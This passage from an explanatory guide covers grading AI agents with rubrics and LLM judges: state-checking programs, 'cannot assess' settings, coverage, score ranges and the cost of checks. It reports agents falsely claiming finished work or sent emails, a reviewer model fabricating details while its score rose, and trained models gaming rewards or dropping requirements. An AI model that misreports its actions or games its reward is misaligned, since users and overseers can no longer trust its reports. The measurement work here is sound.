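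Tools don't always help a judge. In a smaller test, Claude Sonnet 4.5's F1 on file tasks fell from 69.8% to 62.7% when it was given tools, though it improved on the other two kinds of task. DeepSeek's scores generally rose when Shi and colleagues let it take more steps, and raising a low limit helped most. If a judge stops after one query, a developer may therefore want to raise its step limit before trying a different model.

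### Programs that read the final state

If a criterion names an exact state, a program can check for that state without a judge. Wei, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *OpenComputer*, wrote such programs for 1,000 tasks in 33 desktop applications, using AI agents to do much of the work. The programs read saved files, databases and the applications' own interfaces.

To test them, Wei and colleagues sampled 120 tasks and had people grade the completed runs. They also gave the runs to an LLM judge, which used the trace to choose the most informative steps and then graded the screenshots from those steps. The judge could request more screenshots.

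| Grader | Agreement with people on whole tasks | Agreement on single items |
|---|---|---|
| Programs that read the final state | 113 of 120 | 97.3% |
| LLM judge with screenshots | 95 of 120 | 92.2% |

A 5-point gap on single items became a 15-point gap on whole tasks, because each task has about seven items and misjudging one can change the verdict on the task. Many of the judge's errors involved details that are hard to see. For instance, an agent might type two values into one spreadsheet cell when they belong in two adjacent cells. The screenshot looks almost right, but a program that reads the cells can detect the mistake.

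The comparison favours the programs because Wei and colleagues built them for these tasks and then repaired them. Before the repairs, the programs agreed with people on 85.2% of the same 120 tasks, or about 102. That was 7 more than the LLM judge, while the final version led by 18. A developer who writes a check and never tests it should expect an advantage closer to 7 tasks than to 18.

The repairs relied on an LLM judge too. Wei and colleagues ran an agent on 450 simple tasks and compared the programs' verdicts with the judge's. The two disagreed on 159 tasks. The researchers traced 76 of these disagreements to faults in the programs and fixed 68 of the 76 within three attempts. This suggests that a fallible judge can be useful even where a program gives the final verdict, because their disagreements show which checks to re-examine.

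Some requirements are hard for a program to check. Wei and colleagues left out 17 tasks that each had at least one item their code couldn't fully check. In a diagram, for example, a program may find an arrow and two boxes but not be able to tell whether the arrow connects them as intended. The results therefore don't show how well programs would check a rubric with many visual items.

Checking can also change the state being checked. For some applications, Wei and colleagues try to save the file after the agent stops, so that the checking program has something to read. This is sensible if the criterion is about the contents of a spreadsheet. But if the criterion were "The assistant saved the file", the extra save would turn a fail into a pass. Similarly, a program that checks C4 must not make the mail server retry stuck messages.

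### How often assistants make false claims

A benchmark's failure rate doesn't show how often assistants claim things they haven't done. GPT-5.4, the best agent in the tests by Wei and colleagues, fully completed 68.3% of the tasks, but it may have admitted failing the others. Starace and colleagues provided more direct evidence in 2025 by reading their agents' logs. All but one of the models often stopped early, saying either that they had finished the whole replication or that they had met a problem they couldn't solve. None of those models averaged above 13.2% in that setup, so claims to have finished were far from true. However, Starace and colleagues didn't count these claims separately from the admissions of failure, and the models they tested are now old.

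A developer can measure the rate for a particular assistant by recording what it claims to have done and what it actually did. Suppose 200 runs of the VAT task give these results.

| | An email went out | No email went out |
|---|---|---|
| The reply claims an email | 135 | 15 |
| The reply claims no email | 5 | 45 |

Of the 150 claims, 15 are false, so a user who reads "I have emailed the finance team" will be misled 10% of the time. In 15 of the 60 runs without an email, or 25%, the assistant claims to have sent one. The 10% could fall just because the mail server became more reliable. The 25% better measures how the assistant reports a failure, so the developer should use it to compare two assistants that work with different mail servers.

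The developer should then look at the traces of the 15 false claims. If 12 contain a call to the mail tool that returned no error, the main problem is the tool, and making it report failures would probably prevent most of the false claims. Only the other three, which contain no call, should count as invented actions.

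## When to attach a tool, record no verdict or drop the criterion

Even with good tools, a judge will lack evidence for some criteria. The mail server may have kept no record, a search may have found nothing, or a check may cost too much. The grading program still has to give these criteria a value or leave them out. For the VAT reply, this choice alone can move the score from 33% to 100%.

### Letting the judge say it can't tell

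*Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) presents open-source grading software that lets a judge answer "cannot assess" instead of pass or fail. The developer chooses how that answer counts.

| Setting | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Skip (the default) | The item and its weight both leave the total |
| Partial | The item earns a fixed share of its marks, such as half |
| Fail | The item counts as failed |
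| Zero | Not explained, but presumably the item gets a value of 0 |

For an ordinary criterion, zero and fail should both give no marks. They could differ for a criterion with a negative weight, such as "The reply reports an action that didn't happen", where a value of 0 means no penalty. A developer who wants unproven claims to lose marks should test how the chosen setting handles such a criterion.

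If the judge can't assess any of the criteria and skips them all, the software gives a score of 0. For example, if the rubric contained only C3, C4 and C5 and the judge abstained on all three, the VAT reply would score 0%. Adding C1, the length limit, would raise the score to 100%.

These settings take effect only when the judge reports that it can't tell whether a criterion is met. Autorubric's current prompt tells the judge to do this rarely, for instance when an attachment is missing, and not when it can make a reasonable inference. A judge could follow that prompt and still pass C4, because when an assistant says it sent an email, it seems reasonable to infer that it did.

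One of Rao and Callison-Burch's tests suggests that judges seldom abstain on factual questions. Gemini 3 Flash graded 100 chatbot conversations on several criteria, including factual accuracy. On accuracy, it gave all 100 a pass or a fail, though it could have answered "cannot assess". It wrongly passed 11 of the 28 replies that contained errors and wrongly failed 2 of the 72 accurate ones. Many of the facts were probably common knowledge, so abstaining on most of them would have been a mistake, but abstaining on those 11 replies would have prevented false passes. A language model wrote both the conversations and the reference labels, so some of the labels may be wrong.

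The judge did use a similar option on another criterion, the specificity of advice, where "Not applicable" was meant for questions that didn't call for concrete advice. The judge chose it 16 times. It appeared 9 times in the reference labels, and only 6 cases were the same. Ten items were therefore left out of the scores when they should have counted. A judge that never chose the option would have agreed with the labels 91 times out of 100, compared with 87 for this one. Deciding that a question doesn't apply is different from noticing that evidence is missing, so these figures are only weak evidence of how well judges abstain. Rao and Callison-Burch don't compare the four settings with one another either.

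If the rubric names the evidence for each item, such as the sent-mail folder for C4, the grading program can record "no verdict" whenever that evidence is missing, without asking the judge.

### Failing whatever lacks proof

ReVeR, the system that counted the letter p with a program, is stricter. Its rubrics contain hard rules, which a reply either meets or fails, and principles, which the judge scores from 0 to 100. If the judge doesn't have enough evidence that a reply meets a hard rule, the reply gets 0 for that rule.

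The advantage of this is that a false claim gets no credit. An assistant gets credit for running the tests only if it leaves a record of the run. The drawback is that an assistant that did the work also gets no credit if the judge can't see the record, as with C4 on Monday.

In ReVeR, if the judge wrongly gives a hard rule a 0 because it couldn't confirm that the reply met it, high scores on the principles can't make up for the loss. The score is the number of hard rules met plus a fraction below 1 for the principles. A reply that meets three hard rules and scores 0 on every principle gets 3.00, while one that meets two hard rules and scores 100 on every principle gets 2.99.

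A reply can fail because of a fault in the judge's own program. Liu and Wang trained ReVeR's judge on records of a larger model's judgments, and in 17.2% of those records the larger model's program crashed or ran out of time. The larger model had no second attempt, so any hard rule that depended on the program's output could fail for lack of evidence. The finished judge gets up to three attempts. A developer who fails unproven items should log the reason for each failure, to distinguish a missing email from a crashed check.

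Failing a criterion by default has different effects when the verdict determines what happens next. The *Rubric scorer* in Mastra, a framework for building AI agents, gives 1 if the agent's work meets every required criterion and 0 otherwise. It also sends the reasons back to the agent, which keeps working until it gets a 1 or reaches a step limit. A wrong fail on C4 could therefore lead the agent to send another duplicate email in every round.

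*Direct Reasoning Optimization* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) uses yes-or-no criteria to decide whether to train on a group of replies. In the paper's experiments, at least one reply in the group has to meet each criterion, and the replies with the highest reward each have to meet at least 60% of the criteria. If a group falls short, training skips it, but the same task comes up again later.

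If the judge in such a system answered "no" whenever it was uncertain, it would fail every reply on C4 and reject every group. The model would then never learn from the VAT task, though no single assistant would lose marks. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues check for impossible criteria by first testing whether a reference answer meets each one. This would catch C4 if the judge required proof, but a judge that accepts claims without proof would pass a reference answer that merely states that the email was sent.

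Software can also record neither a pass nor a fail for an item that nothing can check. Drupal's documentation page *Rubrics and deterministic checks* describes a check that reuses a second rubric. If that rubric contains nothing the program can run, the program marks the check as non-executable and doesn't fail the run. However, some mistakes by the check's author, such as a path that doesn't exist, cause a fail. That is unfair to the work under test, but someone is more likely to notice and fix the check than if the program had skipped it silently.

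Each rule for an unsettled item favours a different kind of assistant.

| Rule | Case for it | Who loses |
|---|---|---|
| Pass it | Nobody loses marks because a record is missing | Assistants that admit unfinished work |
| Fail it | A false claim earns nothing | Assistants that did the work but have no proof the judge can see |
| Leave it out | Only settled items affect the score | Assistants that do well on the items left out |
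| Give half marks | It limits the error on any one item to half a mark | Assistants that did the work, which score the same as those that didn't |

Leaving criteria without a verdict out of the score can also reward vagueness. Suppose the judge can see the Irish VAT law and gives verdicts on C1, C2 and the old wording of C5. The VAT reply states 21%, fails C5 and scores 2/3. If it had said "the correct rate" without a number, the judge might have been unable to assess C5, and the reply would have scored 2/2. The rewritten C5 avoids this by failing a reply that gives no rate. The judge should record "no verdict" only when the assistant was not responsible for supplying the missing evidence.

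When ReVeR produces no valid verdicts for a reply, Liu and Wang count this as an error if they are testing the judge, skip the reply if they are picking the best of several, and give it no reward in training. These different treatments make sense, because skipping one reply is harmless when there are 15 others to choose from, while leaving hard cases out of a test would make the judge look more accurate than it is.

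### One reply, five totals

Suppose a careful judge can settle only C1 and C2. The table below applies each rule to two replies. The first is the VAT reply, which has the wrong rate and a false claim about the email. The second is from an assistant that used 23%, passed the tests and sent the email, but didn't say plainly what it had changed. This second reply meets C1, C3, C4 and C5 and fails C2.

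| Treatment of C3 to C6 | VAT reply | Second reply |
|---|---|---|
| Pass them all | 6/6 = 1.00 | 5/6 = 0.83 |
| Fail them all | 2/6 = 0.33 | 1/6 = 0.17 |
| Leave them out | 2/2 = 1.00 | 1/2 = 0.50 |
| Give half marks | 4/6 = 0.67 | 3/6 = 0.50 |
| Check C3 to C5 and drop C6 | 3/5 = 0.60 | 4/5 = 0.80 |

Leaving out the items the judge can't verify gives the VAT reply the same 100% as believing everything it says. Leaving them out looks more cautious, but a reader who sees only the score can't tell which rule produced it.

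All four rules that use no evidence also rank the VAT reply above the second one, although only the second assistant did the job. Only the checks put the second reply ahead, because each of the four rules, whether strict or lenient, treats C3 to C6 the same way for both replies.

### Reporting what the score covers

Coverage is the share of a rubric's weight on which the judge reached a verdict based on evidence. Let P be the weight of the items that passed on evidence, F the weight of those that failed on evidence, and U the weight of those without a verdict. Then

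coverage = (P + F) / (P + F + U).

The judge that settles only C1 and C2 has a coverage of 2/6 (33%), whichever rule it applies to the other four. Adding checks on C3, C4 and C5 raises coverage to 5/6 (83%). A developer who drops C6 should still divide by the weight of all six original items. Otherwise, deleting C6 would by itself raise coverage to 100%.

"Coverage" has other meanings, so a report should define it. Rao and Callison-Burch use a "coverage score" from a research benchmark. It measures the share of the total weight that belongs to criteria the response meets. By that definition, a judge that accepted every claim in the VAT reply would report 100% coverage.

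A developer can also report the lowest and highest scores that the missing verdicts allow:

lowest = P / (P + F + U), highest = (P + U) / (P + F + U).

For the VAT reply, P is 2, F is 0 and U is 4, so the range runs from 0.33 to 1.00. For the second reply, it runs from 0.17 to 0.83. The width of a range is always 1 minus the coverage. These two ranges overlap too much to rank the replies on this evidence. After the checks, they narrow to 0.50–0.67 and 0.67–0.83, with only C6 still open. If the rubric has criteria with negative weights, the lowest score has to include every penalty that the judge couldn't rule out.

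The score from leaving out the unsettled items, P / (P + F), always lies within this range. It equals the score the reply would get if it passed the unsettled items at the same rate as the settled ones. That is a poor assumption when the settled items are easy, such as keeping a reply under 150 words. If no settled item failed, P / (P + F) is 1, the highest score in the range.

The range accounts only for missing verdicts, so the true score can still fall outside it if some of the recorded verdicts are wrong. Rao and Callison-Burch had two judges grade long reports from three AI research systems on 931 criteria. For OpenAI's system, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave an average score of 0.62 and Gemini 3 Flash gave 0.77.

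Ranges can save work if the developer only needs to know whether a reply reaches a pass mark. Suppose the pass mark is 4/6. A reply that has already failed C1, C2 and C5 can't get more than 3/6, so the developer doesn't need to run its tests or look for its email. The VAT reply's initial range includes the pass mark, so its checks could change the outcome.

An assistant's average score over many replies is easier to estimate than its score on each reply. Suppose an assistant writes 1,000 replies that all claim it sent an email, and nobody has checked whether it did. C4 could add anything from 0 to 0.17 to the assistant's average score. If a developer checks 100 of the replies at random and finds that 80 of the emails were sent, the true share is probably between about 72% and 88%. That puts C4's contribution between 0.12 and 0.15, which may be precise enough to compare two assistants. But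 the sample doesn't show which of the other 900 replies are false, so it can't provide a correct reward for each one.

### Choosing what to do with each item

The following order puts the cheapest remedies first.

| Situation | What to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The text settles the item | Let the judge read it, or count with a program | C1, C2 |
| The fact is fixed and somebody can look it up in advance | Write it into the criterion | C5 |
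| The answer depends on what the assistant wrote or did, and a check costs less than the errors it prevents | Attach the tool | C3, C4 |
| Checking every reply costs too much | Check a random sample, send important cases to a person, or record no verdict | C4, if someone has to open each mailbox by hand |
| Nobody can say what would settle the item | Ask its author to choose a source, and drop the item if they can't | C6 |

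One rubric can combine several of these options. Promptfoo's *Model-graded metrics*, the documentation of a tool for testing language models, lists a grader that reads the output, another that can search the web, and a third that can inspect files and tool records. A developer could use the first for C2, the second for C5 if that criterion kept its old wording, and the third for C3. The third could judge C4 only if the developer gave it access to the sent mail.

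The last three options in the fourth row suit different purposes. Checking a random sample is enough to estimate how often an assistant makes false claims. In training, the developer also has to check often enough that false claims don't raise the assistant's expected reward. The required rate depends on the penalty, as calculated earlier. A person is better when one wrong verdict would do serious harm, such as when a company is about to send 500 corrected invoices. Recording no verdict suits a judge that is reliable on some cases and uncertain on others. A calibration set like the one Badshah and colleagues used can help limit errors in the verdicts the judge does give.

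### What a check is worth

Suppose the judge is wrong about C4 in 20% of replies when it has only the text and in 3% when it can look at the sent mail. If each error costs €1, the check saves

(0.20 − 0.03) × €1 = €0.17 per reply.

The developer should attach the tool if it costs less than the errors it would prevent. A €0.02 search of the mail server is well worth it. Paying a person €2 to check is worth it only if an error costs more than about €12 and the person makes no more mistakes than the tool.

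The cost of building the check matters too. If it takes €300 of a programmer's time and each run costs €0.02, the developer gains a net €0.15 per reply and recovers the €300 after 2,000 replies. For a rubric that will grade only 50 replies, it would be cheaper to open the mailbox by hand for a few and report the rest as unsettled.

Rao and Callison-Burch collected verdicts on research reports for about 4 US cents each with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.7 cents with Gemini 3 Flash. Those judges only read the reports. A check that took four calls of the same size would cost about 16 cents with Sonnet, which is close to the limit in this example, and about 3 cents with Gemini.

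So far, both kinds of error have cost the same. But a false pass that leaves the finance team unaware of a tax mistake may do more harm than a false fail that makes someone check the mailbox for no reason. Suppose a false pass costs €5 and a false fail still costs €1. Suppose also that 80 of every 100 claims are true, that a blind judge passes all 100, and that the judge with the tool makes one false pass and two false fails per 100 replies.

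| Method | Cost of errors per reply, both kinds €1 | Cost of errors per reply, false pass €5 |
|---|---|---|
| Pass every claim | €0.20 | €1.00 |
| Fail every claim | €0.80 | €0.80 |
| Check with the tool | €0.03 | €0.07 |

The tool now saves €0.93 per reply compared with passing every claim. However, the developer could also fail every claim without paying for any checks, and that is now the cheaper default, so the tool is worth at most €0.80 − €0.07 = €0.73, still more than four times as much as before. If a person could settle each case without mistakes for €0.50, that would be cheaper than either default, and the tool would have to cost less than €0.43 to be cheaper still.

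The tool's value depends on the type of error as well as the number. If all 20 of the blind judge's errors had been false fails, they would have cost only €0.20 per reply, and the tool would have been worth €0.13.

These calculations need measured error rates, which the developer can get from a few dozen replies with known outcomes, including matched controls like those of Shah and colleagues. The developer usually has to guess how much harm an error does, so it helps to repeat the calculation with half and twice that figure. If the decision stays the same, the developer doesn't need a better estimate.

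### Dropping a criterion

Dropping C6 is right if nobody can say which guidance it means. Peng and colleagues dropped such criteria when they built RuVerBench. Training on the judge's guess could teach an assistant to follow the wrong document. Dropping a criterion also makes sense when another test already covers the requirement, for instance if the company runs the test suite on every code change.

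Dropping an item because it is hard to check is riskier. Without C3 to C6, the rubric would measure only length and clarity. "I deleted invoice.py" is short and says plainly what the assistant changed, so it would get full marks. The length limit would also count for half of the score instead of a sixth.

If developers drop a criterion because it is hard to check, a rising score can hide the failures it would have caught. Rao and Callison-Burch had a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, review ten scientific papers and graded the reviews on ten criteria. A second model used the failed criteria to rewrite the reviewer's instructions, and the average score rose from 0.47 to 0.85. The reviewer still made up details in 40–60% of its reviews. This showed up only because one of the criteria penalized factual misrepresentation. Without that criterion, the remaining scores would have made the reviewer look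 nearly finished.

In training, a model may stop meeting a requirement that no longer affects its reward. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues trained a model to revise paragraphs of scientific papers. Its main reward was higher when its reasoning made a reference revision more likely. Without additional yes-or-no criteria, the model sometimes stopped revising the paragraphs and still received a high reward. With the criteria, a judge preferred the trained model's revisions to the original model's 61.6% of the time, compared with 57.8% without them.

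A model that writes rubrics can also drop requirements without anyone deciding to. Liu and Wang trained ReVeR's rubric-writing model by rewarding it whenever its rubric led the judge to score the better of two replies higher. After this training, its rubrics for instruction-following tasks matched 39.2% of the criteria that experts had written, down from 47.2%. The lost criteria included plain requirements such as writing entirely in Spanish. Yet the judge picked the better reply slightly more often, 62.1% of the time compared with 61.0%. The reward did little to preserve a requirement that both replies met, even though the next reply might break it. A person should therefore compare an automatically written rubric with the task, because a rubric can help the judge pick the better reply and still be incomplete.

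Anyone who drops a requirement should name it next to the score, for example "2/2 on length and clarity. Not assessed: tests, email to the finance team, VAT rate, company guidance." They should also say whether another test covers it. A monthly check of 50 mailboxes could cover the email, as could a set of practice tasks on a mail server deliberately set up to fail.

Dropping an item changes the scale as well. If C6 was counted as a fail, removing it raises the fully checked VAT reply's score from 3/6 to 3/5, although the reply is the same. To compare an assistant's scores from before and after the change, the developer has to recalculate the old ones without C6.
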